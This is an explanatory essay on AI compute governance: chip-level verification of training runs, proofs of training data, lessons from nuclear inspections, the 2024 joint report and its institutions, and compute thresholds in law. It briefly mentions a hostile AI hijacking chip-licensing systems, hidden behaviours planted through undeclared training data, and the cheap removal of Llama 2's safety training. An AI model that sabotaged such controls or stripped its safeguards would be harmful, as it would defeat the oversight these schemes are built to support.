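In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist then at Harvard, worked out how to collect such evidence. Chinchilla was a language model that DeepMind had trained the year before using about 6 × 10²³ operations. Shavit's method was meant to give a government high confidence that nobody was using a large number of AI chips for a training run that broke agreed rules. A government could apply it to its own companies, or two governments could apply it to each other. It was meant to leave consumer devices unaffected and keep everyone's models, data and methods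 private.

The design works as follows:

1. **The chip saves snapshots.** Its firmware, the basic software that controls the hardware, occasionally copies the model weights in the chip's memory and computes a cryptographic hash of them. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters the original by even one bit, and that reveals nothing about the original. The chip stores the hash or sends it to a server that the inspector trusts.
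2. **The developer keeps a record of the run.** The record contains the training data, the code and settings, and a series of saved weights.
3. **An inspector picks chips at random,** confirms that the firmware is genuine, and reads out the hashes.
4. **The developer explains each hash.** It shows which saved weights produced the hash, and then proves that the training run in its record really leads to those weights. The inspector can then read off how much compute the run used and whether it kept to the rules.
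5. **Governments track the supply of chips** from the factory onwards, so that nobody can build up a large stock that inspectors don't know about.

The chip's snapshots record that a developer had certain weights on a certain chip, so the developer cannot later deny that the run happened. They do not show whether the run was legal. A developer who cannot produce a record that matches the snapshots fails the inspection, whatever the run was for, so the inspector does not have to recognise a forbidden model by looking at it.

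The fourth step is the most delicate because the record contains what a developer wants to keep secret. A zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing anything else, could in principle solve this problem, but Shavit judged such proofs far too slow for large training runs. Shavit instead proposed using a neutral computing cluster that both sides trust. The developer would load the record onto the cluster, which would run the agreed tests and show the inspector only the result.

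### How many chips to check

The inspector doesn't need to visit every chip, because a large training run leaves snapshots on many chips and one of them is enough to reveal it. Suppose that a country has 100,000 registered chips and that 1,000 of them, or 1%, have worked on a hidden run. A randomly chosen chip misses the run 99% of the time. The chance that 300 random checks all miss it is 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times, which is about 5%. So 300 checks find the run about 95% of the time. In general, if a fraction *f* of the chips took part and the inspector checks *n* of them:

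chance of finding the run = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

The number of checks rises quickly as the hidden run gets smaller:

| Chips in the hidden run | Share of 100,000 chips | Checks for a 95% chance | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 100 | 0.1% | About 3,000 | About 4,600 |

This assumes that every chip in the run has saved a snapshot by the time the inspector comes. If only half of them had, 300 checks would find the run 78% of the time, and the inspector would need about 600 to reach 95% again. Chips therefore must save snapshots often enough for a run of a few weeks to leave many. But a developer would gain little by spreading the same work over more chips for a shorter time. With twice as many chips for half as long, each chip is about half as likely to hold a snapshot, but the inspector is twice as likely to pick one that took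 part. The chance of detection depends on total chip time, which is roughly equivalent to training compute.

By the same formula, a rule against training runs of a fixed size takes more checks to enforce each year as the world's stock of chips grows. A thousand H100s, running at a third of their top speed, could train a model of Chinchilla's size in about 20 days. If xAI's Colossus 2 consisted of 1.5 million H100s, those thousand chips would be less than 0.07% of the site, and an inspector would need about 4,500 checks there to have a 95% chance of catching the run. The number of checks needed to enforce a rule against the largest runs of the day does not grow, as long as those runs keep using about the same share of all chips.

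### What the design takes for granted

Shavit assumed that the training runs worth detecting are large, that governments know how many AI chips exist and who has them, and that inspectors can trust the firmware's records.

The assumption about large runs has held up best. Leading models still take data centres full of AI chips, although the compute needed to reach a given capability keeps falling. Samar Ansari notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that start-ups have also trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on machines on different continents connected over the ordinary internet. Such distributed training is a bigger problem for methods that look for unusually large or power-hungry buildings than for Shavit's, because random checks on registered chips work just as well when the chips are far apart, though inspectors have to travel more.

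Counting chips was more doubtful. In Shavit's favour, fewer than two dozen plants could make chips at 14 nm or below in 2023, so governments could in principle count new chips as they left the factory. But millions of chips had already gone to unregistered buyers. This gap would shrink over several years as older chips wore out and made up a smaller share of the total. The larger obstacle is political. China now makes its own AI chips, which an inspector who checked only chips from TSMC would miss, so a scheme between rivals needs access to the factories of both.

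The firmware was the weakest of the three assumptions. An H100 checks at startup that its firmware carries Nvidia's signature but, like the chip's other security features, this check does little against an owner who can open the machine. By Shavit's arithmetic, 300 random checks are as likely to catch a developer who has tampered with every chip in a hidden 1,000-chip run as one who has tampered with none, provided that tampering leaves visible traces. The chips therefore don't have to be tamper-proof, as long as inspectors can see when someone has tampered with them. Ansari argues for this standard too, and points out that altering thousands of chips one at a time would take an implausible amount of work even for a state. A flaw introduced at the factory would be a more serious threat, because it would affect a whole production run without leaving any sign on a particular chip.

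Shavit also named a problem in the design, "Proof-of-Training-Transcript", and left it for others to solve. Nobody knew how to check efficiently that a developer's record of a training run was true. The developer could try to write a harmless-looking record that ended in the same weights as the real run, and the inspector would need a way to tell it from a true one.

### Proving what a model learned from

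Four months later, *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) took up the largest part of the problem, which was how a developer could prove which data had produced a model. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud started from "proof of learning", a method that Hengrui Jia and colleagues had proposed in 2021 for settling who had trained a disputed model. That method only had to stop cheats with less compute than the original developer, whereas a regulator has to catch cheating by the original developer, who has all the compute and time that went into the real run.

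An inspector can check a developer's record of a training run by repeating one segment of the run, from one checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) to the next. The record passes if the repeated segment ends close to the reported checkpoint, relative to how far the weights moved in between. Choi and colleagues pointed out that a government repeating whole runs would spend as much on compute as all the developers it inspected combined. Even a full repeat wouldn't produce exactly the same weights, because small variations in the hardware make every run come out slightly differently. Repeating segments still takes a lot of compute, so the inspector needs a way to choose which ones to repeat.

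For this they used a phenomenon that they believed nobody had described before. A language model predicts a text slightly better just after it has trained on it, and the advantage fades as training goes on. They measured the effect for each piece of text:

memorisation = average loss on texts the model never saw − loss on this text

A lower loss means better prediction, so a positive number means the model predicts this text better than unfamiliar text. If the record is accurate, memorisation of a segment's data jumps at the checkpoint right after that segment, but the jump is missing if the developer invented the checkpoint instead of training. Running a model over text takes much less compute than training it, so the inspector can apply this test to every segment, on a random 1% of the data. Choi and colleagues estimate that their new tests take 1.3% of the compute used for the original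 run, not counting any segments the inspector repeats.

The protocol also had to stop a developer from constructing an innocent dataset after training to fit the finished weights. Training normally starts from random weights and goes through the data in random order. The protocol requires the developer to derive both from a hash of the dataset. Changing even one bit of the data afterwards produces a completely different order, which no longer fits the checkpoints. To pass off a false dataset as the real one, a developer would therefore have to choose it before training and then actually train on it.

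Most of the experiments used GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters. The researchers trained it on 8.8 billion tokens of web text with four GPUs and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, 18 in all. They also tested published checkpoints of three Pythia models, with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, because the exact order of Pythia's training data was public. The memorisation effect was clearer in the larger models, which is encouraging for using the method on models hundreds of times larger. It was weaker near the end of training, when the weights change less.

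The tests caught every kind of forged record in the earlier literature that the team considered practical at scale. They also caught developers who claimed to have trained on more data than they had, even when the difference was small. Undeclared extra data was harder to detect, and it matters more because a developer with something to hide would most likely leave it off the list. The memorisation test can't detect it because the inspector doesn't know which texts to try, but repeating the segment that contains it does. In the GPT-2 experiments, this worked when the extra data was computer code amounting to 5% of one segment's data. An inspector who repeated three of the 18 segments at random would use a sixth of the original compute for a one-in-six chance of picking the right one. Extra data usually makes the weights move unusually far, so the inspector can look for segments where that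 happened. A modest amount of data in a few segments can still go undetected, so the method can't reliably catch a copyrighted book or a small set of examples that gives a model a hidden behaviour.

The protocol also fails for reinforcement learning, because the model produces much of its own training data during the run, so the developer can't fix the order of that data in advance. This was a minor restriction in 2023, but leading models now get so much reinforcement learning that a method covering only pre-training would leave much of their problem-solving ability unexplained. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed this gap, along with the related problem of proving that a developer did *not* use a certain dataset.

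Confidentiality also remained unresolved. Choi and colleagues assumed that the inspector would see the data, code and weights and keep them safe, and they suggested Shavit's neutral cluster for anyone who could not accept that. The inspector would also need hardware similar to the developer's to repeat a segment, a considerable demand when a leading company trains on a hundred thousand chips. Choi and colleagues called their tests an opening proposal and did not claim to have proved them secure.

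### Lessons from nuclear inspections

Verification tests work only if states let inspectors in. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) examined how states had come to accept inspections of their nuclear programmes, which are more sensitive than data centres. For AI, it considered only rules on training with thousands of specialised chips that have verification built in, as Shavit had proposed. Mauricio Baker did most of the research as a contractor for OpenAI's policy research team.

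Thorough nuclear inspections have a good record. Baker found no known major failure in the strongest system for each of three kinds of treaty: those against the spread of nuclear weapons, those limiting American and Russian arsenals, and those banning tests. In about 50 years, no state tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under the standard safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). However, some of these systems have rarely faced a serious attempt at cheating, so their record may be due as much to the lack of attempts as to the inspections.

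The IAEA's original safeguards concentrated on facilities that states had declared, and Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret ones that the inspectors missed. Part of Iraq's weapons programme was in buildings next to those the inspectors visited. The negotiators of the safeguards had expected intelligence agencies to find secret plants, and had thought most countries could not master the whole process. After the Gulf War of 1991 exposed the Iraqi programme, the IAEA began to use powers it had neglected, and dozens of states agreed to more intrusive inspections.

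The AI equivalent of a secret enrichment plant is a building full of unregistered chips. Random checks can't find it because inspectors choose only from registered chips. The Iraqi case is therefore a warning more about Shavit's last step, tracking the chip supply, than about the snapshots.

Baker expected the main objections to AI inspections to concern secrecy, cost and the lack of precedent, and found that states had overcome each of these in the nuclear case. The United States and Russia let each other's inspectors count the warheads on a missile while a soft cover hid the warheads' design. Almost all states disclosed where their nuclear power stations were. By Baker's rough calculation, inspecting the data centres used for the largest AI projects would cost about the same as nuclear non-proliferation inspections or less. States also built up their nuclear inspection systems gradually.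 The first IAEA safeguards covered only research reactors, and governments at that time would have regarded unannounced inspections as an intolerable breach of sovereignty.

Baker called the conclusion "qualified optimism" and attached considerable conditions to it. Researchers first have to develop secure, affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets. States also have to set up a limited inspection system early, with powers they can quickly expand when they want to. Baker acknowledged that governments would probably tolerate less for AI than they had for nuclear weapons.

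The comparison is also weaker for a technical reason, because nuclear work leaves physical traces, while a finished computation leaves none once someone has cleared the memory. IAEA inspectors took samples at three suspected sites in Iran and found particles of processed uranium at all of them, which Iran struggled to explain. A data centre gives off heat, but the heat doesn't show whether the chips were training a model or simulating the weather. An AI inspector therefore depends on records that the chips themselves have kept.

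### What later research found feasible

The next designs tried to make the hardware more trustworthy and the inspections less intrusive. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a sealed enclosure containing an AI chip, its memory and a second, simpler "guarantee processor". Everything that goes in or out passes through the guarantee processor, which can encrypt, sign and record it. Shavit's firmware only stores evidence for an inspector to interpret later, whereas a guarantee processor could analyze some of it itself and issue a signed statement, for example that a run had stayed below an agreed number of operations, without disclosing anything else. The owner or a government could also set it to block work that broke a rule. If someone forced the enclosure open, the device would erase its secret keys or disable itself permanently.

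*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a study for ARIA, a British government agency that funds speculative research, compared ways of building such a system. Chipmakers could integrate the guarantee processor into new chips. Other options were to add an enclosure to existing chips or to do part of the job with new firmware alone. Both would be available sooner but easier to defeat. The designers were confident that some version would work, but expected that early ones might have to compromise on security and that a high standard of physical protection could take several years. Nobody has published how much a processor that handles all of a chip's traffic would slow the chip down.

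A separate design by James Petrie omits the enclosure and spreads about 10,000 tiny security blocks across the chip. Each block stops working unless it regularly receives a valid licence. At 40,000 transistors each, the blocks would take up 400 million of the H100's 80 billion transistors, or 0.5%. Ansari suspects that blocks this small leave too little room for protection against a skilled attacker.

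Research on international agreements in 2025 mostly kept Shavit's focus on thousands of chips working for months, but set a harder test, requiring methods to withstand a government determined to cheat and still protect every participant's secrets. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which argues that states should be able to pause large training runs, describes guarantee processors as a possible foundation for many kinds of control. It also calls them "conceptual" and recommends working on simpler licensing schemes in the meantime.

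*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, from April 2026, is the most systematic assessment so far. Ansari rated 20 mechanisms on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative" and found that those a treaty would need most were among the least developed. Most of the deployable ones help a regulator watch cooperative companies. For example, software that looks at power use, network traffic and chip activity has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but nobody has systematically tested it on users who were trying to disguise their work. Applied to the parts of Shavit's scheme and its successors, the findings look like this:

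| Part | State of development | New chips needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Weight snapshots saved by firmware | Proposal | Not for a basic version; yes to resist a determined owner |
| Checking a training record | Tested on models of up to a billion parameters; does not cover reinforcement learning | No |
| Inspecting data centres | Possible now | No |
| Register of AI chips | Possible in the near term | No |
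| Counting a chip's operations | H100s have counters, but for finding faults, not for stopping cheats | Yes, for a secure version |
| Signed reports on a chip's state (remote attestation) | On sale for commercial customers | Yes, to resist a government |
| Guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure | Design | Yes, or an enclosure added to existing chips |

This assessment was already too pessimistic in one respect when it came out, because it relied on an older account in which Nvidia's confidential computing protected only one GPU at a time. But better protection for customers' secrets does not give an inspector a record they can trust even if the chip's owner tries to deceive them.

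The schedule is a harder problem. Onni Aarne and colleagues, whom Ansari cites, estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop secure mechanisms, and that it would take another four years before enough of the chips in use had them. If the firms started now, that would be between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari worries that governments can impose these mechanisms only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips, which may not last. China's difficulties with lithography suggest that there is probably still time, but its chipmakers already produce AI processors that no American or European rule on chip design would cover, and those chips would include the mechanisms only if China wanted them to.

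No law or treaty in force requires AI chips to record what they compute, or requires developers to prove to an inspector that their training records are accurate. Ansari found that the European Union, the United States and Britain had all relied on developers to report their own compute and had no independent technical way to check those reports. The Chip Security Act, the chip hardware bill that has advanced furthest in Congress, would require checks on where a chip is but not on what it computes.

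## The 2024 joint report and the institutions behind the field

By the end of 2023, compute governance included export controls, a reporting threshold in an American executive order and several designs for inspecting chips, but nobody had explained in one place why these belonged together. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* did so in February 2024. Its lead authors were Girish Sastry of OpenAI, Lennart Heim of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), an Oxford non-profit, and Haydn Belfield of Cambridge University. Of its nineteen authors, five worked at OpenAI, four at GovAI and four at Cambridge. The others included Yoshua Bengio, a leading computer scientist in Montreal. Miles Brundage and Shahar Avin, who had led both the 2018 report on malicious uses of AI and the 2020 paper on verifiable claims, were also co-authors.

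Sastry and eighteen colleagues explored twelve policy mechanisms but wrote that they differed significantly over which of these, if any, would be desirable. OpenAI's involvement is also a reason for caution, since a company that trains leading models has an interest in how governments regulate them. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues raised this problem themselves in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary for GovAI, and called such suspicion "healthy".

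### Four properties

The core claim is that four properties make compute easier to govern than anything else AI developers need. It is detectable, because training a leading model takes thousands of chips in a building that draws as much power as a town. It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. It is quantifiable, because anyone can count chips and look up their speed. And its supply chain is concentrated in a few firms. Sastry and colleagues rated the alternatives on the same four properties:

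| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These ratings are judgements, and some are firmer than others. Large data centres are certainly rare. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that about 140 sites worldwide had a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023. But most large data centres contain ordinary processors, so a satellite picture doesn't show whether a site is used to train AI.

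Quantifiability is the least secure of the four properties. Sastry and colleagues wrote that computing power "can be easily measured, reported, and verified". This is true of a chip's specifications, but much less true of the number of operations used to train a particular model, which outsiders can now rarely estimate and inspectors have no proven way to check. Sastry and colleagues distinguished the two quantities in a footnote and conceded that nobody had fully standardised the measurement of training compute.

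### What came from the 2018 papers

Sastry and colleagues credit Tim Hwang as among the first to point out how much compute matters for governance. Hwang contrasted centralised hardware with software and data, which spread freely, and proposed export controls and subsidies. The idea of tracking the world's AI chips comes from the appendix of the 2018 report on malicious uses, which compared it to inspecting fissile material.

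The 2024 report develops that comparison between chips and uranium in an appendix. Using chips to train a model, like enriching uranium, is a long and expensive process that inspectors can monitor. The chip industry looks easier to monitor, because a single company carries out some steps in making advanced chips, while each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. But chips don't emit radiation that border guards could detect. The comparison also fails once someone publishes a model's weights, because anyone who downloads them has the finished product of the computing, while someone who reads a published bomb design still needs enriched uranium.

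The 2024 report added a theory of why control over chips might work. Hwang's 2018 paper had mostly described the industry and the tools governments already had. The report borrowed two terms from economics, calling chips "excludable", meaning that people can be kept from using them, and "rivalrous", meaning that one person's use leaves less for everyone else. It also had a measure that Hwang lacked, because OpenAI published its first estimates of training compute two months after his paper. The report gave a whole chapter to the harm that compute governance itself might do, whereas the main worries in 2018 had been about too few suppliers and wasteful races for hardware.

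### Three uses, at different stages of readiness

Sastry and colleagues grouped their twelve mechanisms under three uses. Visibility means using compute to learn who is developing powerful AI. Allocation means changing who gets compute and how much. Enforcement means using compute to prevent or punish rule violations.

Governments were already doing some of this in early 2024 by subsidising chip factories, buying computers for academics, restricting exports and asking developers to report large training runs. Requiring cloud providers to report large customers needed new rules more than new technology. An international chip registry needed a cheap identifier that nobody could remove from a chip. Monitoring what chips compute without exposing trade secrets needed basic research, and the report called enforcement through hardware "highly speculative".

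One hardware idea was to build chips that exchange data at full speed within a fixed group and only slowly with chips outside it. Buyers could use small groups of these chips for science or business but could not easily join thousands together to train a leading model. Governments could allow exports of such chips instead of imposing an outright ban, and the Bureau of Industry and Security had asked for public comments on the approach. However, no such chip existed, and the limit would become less useful as developers learned to train models over slow connections.

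Another idea was a digital licence for each chip that a regulator would renew periodically. If the licence lapsed, the chip would slow down or stop. Sastry and colleagues thought this might be warranted only if the expected harm from AI was extremely high. Anyone who broke into the system, including a hostile AI, could use it to shut down computers people depend on.

The boldest proposal under allocation was a "compute reserve" to control the pace of AI. A government, or several together, would buy most or all advanced AI chips at market price and sell or lease them to users. The reserve's managers would review the evidence on safety regularly, perhaps every six months. If AI was advancing too fast, they might fill half of each order and hold the other half for at least six more months. The reserve could earn money by renting out the held chips for graphics or low-risk AI work.

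The report also discussed a simple limit on chip production, which would raise prices for users who already struggled to pay and discourage companies from building factories. A reserve would keep the incentive to build factories but would probably also raise prices. It would need a lot of money at the start, and its chips would lose value as better ones appeared. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues noted that Nvidia's data-centre revenue had nearly quadrupled in a year, so the cost would also have been rising fast. Sastry and colleagues left open whether it would be wise to give policymakers such power, and no government has set up a reserve.

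The report also discussed a "CERN for AI", named after the European particle physics laboratory, in which countries would share the cost of one very large computing cluster. Rivals could raise their contributions step by step, and the more each one put in, the less likely it would be to have a secret project of the same size. This is a neat answer to the problem of trust, but it would give one organisation great power, and the report found no agreement on who should run it.

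### Five safeguards

Compute governance could expose private information or strengthen governments and companies that already have too much power. Sastry and colleagues proposed five safeguards:

1. **Leave out small-scale computing and computing unrelated to AI.** Data-centre AI chips made up about one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *A major new 19-author report* gives the processor in a PlayStation 5 as an example of what to exempt.
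2. **Protect privacy**, for instance by telling a regulator only whether a computation followed the rules.
3. **Control compute in advance only where later penalties would be inadequate**, as with a disaster too large for anyone to compensate.
4. **Review thresholds and lists of controlled technology** at least once a year.
5. **Limit the regulator's powers in law**, with public consultation, protection for whistleblowers and review by the courts.

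To show how few users a high threshold would affect, Sastry and colleagues wrote that renting enough compute for 10²⁶ operations would cost at least $100 million. Their own assumptions imply far more. They assumed chips with a top speed of 990 × 10¹² operations a second, a utilisation of 30% and a rent of $5.60 an hour:

10²⁶ ÷ (990 × 10¹² × 0.3) ≈ 3.4 × 10¹¹ seconds ≈ 94 million chip-hours ≈ $520 million

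The $100 million figure is roughly the cost of a training run the size of GPT-4's, which used about a fifth of 10²⁶ operations. Correcting this error strengthens the paper's point about 2024. But if rental prices had since fallen in line with the cost of AI computing, 10²⁶ operations would now cost about $170 million, which is why the fourth safeguard matters.

The first safeguard becomes riskier over time because, as algorithms and chips improve, the hardware it exempts can do more, including more that is dangerous. Such hardware already posed some risks by 2023, when researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 model with one GPU and $200. Since compute governance may only delay the spread of dangerous capabilities, Sastry and colleagues proposed using the largest computers to develop defences, such as better cybersecurity, before attackers could do comparable work on ordinary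 machines.

### The institutions

A handful of institutions employed many of the people who wrote on these questions:

| Institution | Began | People | Work on compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI | 2018 at Oxford University, independent since 2021 | Markus Anderljung, Lennart Heim (until 2024) | The joint report, customer checks by cloud providers, thresholds |
| Epoch AI | 2022 | Jaime Sevilla | Estimates of training compute, a list of more than 700 supercomputers |
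| Center for a New American Security (CNAS) | 2007 | Paul Scharre, Tim Fist (until 2024) | Chip smuggling, secure chips |
| RAND | 1948 | Jason Matheny (president from 2022), Lennart Heim (from 2024) | Comparisons of American and Chinese chips and energy |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) | 2023 | Erich Grunewald, Onni Aarne | Chip smuggling, hardware mechanisms |
| Institute for Progress (IFP) | 2022 | Tim Fist (from 2024) | Power supply and sites for data centres |

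The field's two original groups, AI governance researchers and security analysts, increasingly shared staff. Heim moved from an Oxford institute concerned with the long-term future to RAND, which has advised the American military since the 1940s. Anderljung was also an adjunct fellow at CNAS and had been seconded to the British Cabinet Office, according to the biographies published with Heim and colleagues' 2024 article. Fist and Grunewald wrote together about smuggling while working for different think tanks.

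The field also grew. In *Day 2 Opening Remarks*, a speech to a Washington conference, Heim (2025) recalled that technical work on AI policy had been a niche four or five years earlier. The audience numbered 200 or 300, including hardware engineers who had brought GPUs to demonstrate.

### Open Philanthropy's money and the criticism of 2023

Much of the money came from Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, provide most of its funds. It has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how money and careers can do the most good. Many of the movement's members worry about catastrophes caused by AI.

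Open Philanthropy had paid for the launch of CSET in 2019 and later supported GovAI and Epoch AI. In 2023 it gave RAND $5.5 million for research on risks from advanced AI and $10 million for work on biosecurity, according to Naked Capitalism's *"Effective Altruism" Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023). Open Philanthropy later gave another $2.5 million for Matheny to spend at his discretion, citing his earlier work on technology and security, and he chose a policy training programme and a research fund. Semafor's *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* traced IAPS's money to Open Philanthropy as well. Rethink Priorities, another think tank, funded IAPS and had received $2.7 million from Open Philanthropy the year before to study AI governance.

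These sums are small for RAND, whose yearly revenue is hundreds of millions of dollars, but they matter a great deal to a new institute. Because of this funding, readers should not count several of these institutes as fully independent when they recommend the same policy, though the sums don't show that funders dictated anyone's conclusions.

Open Philanthropy also paid for people to work inside government, largely through fellowships from the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Remco Zwetsloot, a former CSET researcher, founded Horizon in 2022 to place people with technical knowledge in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* reports that every fellow who had finished the programme stayed in policy or public service. Founders Pledge was encouraging donations to Horizon, so it had a reason to choose a flattering figure,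 but people worried about Open Philanthropy's lasting influence could also cite it.

*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023), a Politico investigation published in October, reported that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen such fellows. Critics feared that the fellows would draw Congress's attention to the risk of an AI apocalypse and away from present harms, to the benefit of leading AI companies with ties to the network. Fortune (2023) went further and described the influence as covert, which overstates the secrecy, since Open Philanthropy announced many of its grants on its own website. Still, few people outside Washington would have known who was paying a particular congressional adviser.

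In December 2023, Politico reported that RAND had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI, including the section with the reporting requirements. When asked about RAND's role, spokesperson Jeffrey Hiday said that RAND exists to research important topics and share the findings, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023).

The Senate Commerce Committee later published a critical letter to RAND. The letter contrasts a spokesperson's statement that RAND gave initial recommendations for some provisions with Politico's report of "substantial" written drafts. According to the letter, the order contained all six recommendations that a senior RAND official had made to Congress. The two sides disagree about how much RAND wrote, but neither denies that it contributed. This is stronger evidence of influence than exists for most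 think tanks, where the only evidence is that later policy resembles their ideas.

The claim that the reporting rule served the AI companies is harder to support. The rule applied only to training runs larger than any known at the time, so its costs fell on the biggest developers and not on their smaller competitors. The objection is stronger against licences for large training runs, because established companies can afford lawyers and inspections that newcomers can't. Sastry and colleagues mentioned this objection. The order also addressed present harms, with sections on workers, civil rights and privacy.

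### AI Now and the case against concentration

Researchers at the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, drew very different conclusions from similar facts. In *Computational Power and AI* (2023), Vipra and Myers West treated the concentration of compute as the problem to solve. They criticised people who promoted export controls to reduce existential risk "while ignoring near-term harms".

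They described how the companies that control compute use it to gain power over the rest of the industry. In early 2023 Amazon, Microsoft and Google had 65% of the cloud market between them. A cloud provider could invest in an AI start-up that needed chips, earn the money back by renting chips to it, and sell the start-up's models to its own customers. Microsoft, for example, had invested in OpenAI, was its exclusive cloud provider, and had the exclusive right to sell cloud customers access to OpenAI's models.

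Even Microsoft was vulnerable to Nvidia's power as a supplier. Nvidia gave CoreWeave, a smaller cloud company, preferential access to its scarce H100 chips and invested $100 million in the company. CoreWeave then borrowed $2.3 billion using Nvidia chips as collateral, and Microsoft signed a deal to rent computing power from CoreWeave.

Vipra and Myers West mainly wanted governments to use competition law. They proposed separating cloud businesses from both chip design and AI development, and separating Nvidia's chips from CUDA, the software that ties programmers to them, or at least requiring CUDA to work with rival chips. Cloud providers would have to treat all customers equally, as a railway must. They also wanted regulators to stop harmful mergers early, and governments to ban contracts that prevent skilled staff from joining competitors.

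Vipra and Myers West doubted that public money would help by itself. A national research computer that rents capacity from the largest cloud companies makes those companies richer, and subsidies for chip factories can go to the dominant firm. Sastry and colleagues conceded the same about cloud credits for academics. The two schools were also connected through Belfield, who co-wrote a 2022 article on compute and antitrust that Vipra and Myers West cite.

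Sastry and colleagues disagree most plainly with Vipra and Myers West about how concentrated control over compute is. Sastry and colleagues wrote that control over computation was "fairly widely distributed", while Vipra and Myers West called compute "profoundly monopolized at key points in the supply chain". The first description is reasonable for ordinary computing, but the market shares that Sastry and colleagues themselves collected support the second for AI.

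The remedies conflict less than the descriptions do. Breaking up the industry would give a regulator more companies to watch, and if it ever produced rivals to TSMC or ASML, export controls would be harder to maintain. But a duty to treat customers equally would not have to stop a cloud provider from refusing a customer who breaks the law. Vipra and Myers West add that separating cloud companies from AI developers would clarify who is responsible for a model's safety.

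### What participants have revised

Some people in the field expected from early on that its methods would not last. An 80,000 Hours interview from June 2023 is titled *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era and what has to come after*.

The most substantial revision concerns inference. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, considered what would change if developers improved their models mainly by using more compute to run them. The 2024 report had argued for controls on training partly because a stolen model can run on only a few dozen chips. If a model gives its best answers only after a great deal of computing, a thief with that few chips gets much less from it. According to *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, the version on GovAI's website, publishing weights and protecting them would then both matter less. Developers would also have less need for data centres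 that use a lot of power, since copies of a model can run in many places, and this would weaken the claim that advanced AI is easy to detect.

Ord was less certain of the effects if companies used the extra inference during training. A developer can let a model think for a long time, train its successor to reach the same answers quickly, and repeat the process with the successor. This might revive the pattern of ever larger training runs, or it might let AI systems improve themselves in a loop. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* also warned that earlier assumptions "may be breaking down", citing news that OpenAI's gains from larger models were slowing.

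Inference has grown rapidly, as Ord expected. But the largest data centres have kept growing too, so the physical signs that the 2024 report relied on remain. The bigger problem is that an observer who finds such a site is even less able to tell whether its chips are training a new model or running existing ones.

Heim defended the importance of compute in the 2025 speech. After DeepSeek reported using only about 2,000 GPUs, many people concluded that compute no longer mattered and that export controls had failed. Heim thought they had misread a fairly predictable gain in efficiency, but acknowledged that working on compute might have biased this judgment. AI companies' computing has grown since then, which supports Heim's view.

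Heim was less confident about verification than the 2024 report was. "Right now we just kind of trust them," Heim said of AI companies. Heim urged engineers to develop ways to check both companies and countries, and hoped to see more of that work at the next conference, a year or two later.

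## Training-compute thresholds in law

Lawmakers who want to regulate the most advanced AI models have to define which models they mean, ideally before anyone has built them. Most have set a threshold for the number of computing operations used to train a model, and developers who exceed it take on additional duties. *What Are Frontier AI Models*, a briefing from the Washington think tank Third Way, calls this the most common way for laws to define a "frontier model". The main laws and bills all set the threshold at either 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations.

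| Law or bill | Threshold | What crossing it triggers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences; 10²⁰ operations per second for a cluster | Reports to the government on training plans, security and safety tests; reports on clusters | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations | Notice to the European Commission, model evaluations, work to reduce systemic risks, incident reports, cybersecurity | In force; duties began in August 2025, enforcement powers in August 2026 |
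| California SB 1047 | 10²⁶ operations and a training cost above $100 million | Safety protocol, ability to shut the model down, outside audits | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations; more duties if the developer's yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | A public report on each new model and incident reports; larger developers must also publish and follow a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
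| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations, with a similar revenue test | A published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | Signed in December 2025; takes effect in January 2027 |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | 10²⁶ operations, plus further criteria | Risk assessment and reduction throughout the system's life, reports to the science ministry | In force since January 2026, with at least a year's grace before fines |

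Congress has not enacted a training-compute threshold. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a threshold of 10²⁶ operations in a bill that would require developers to submit their most advanced systems to federal testing.

### The American order and its two limits

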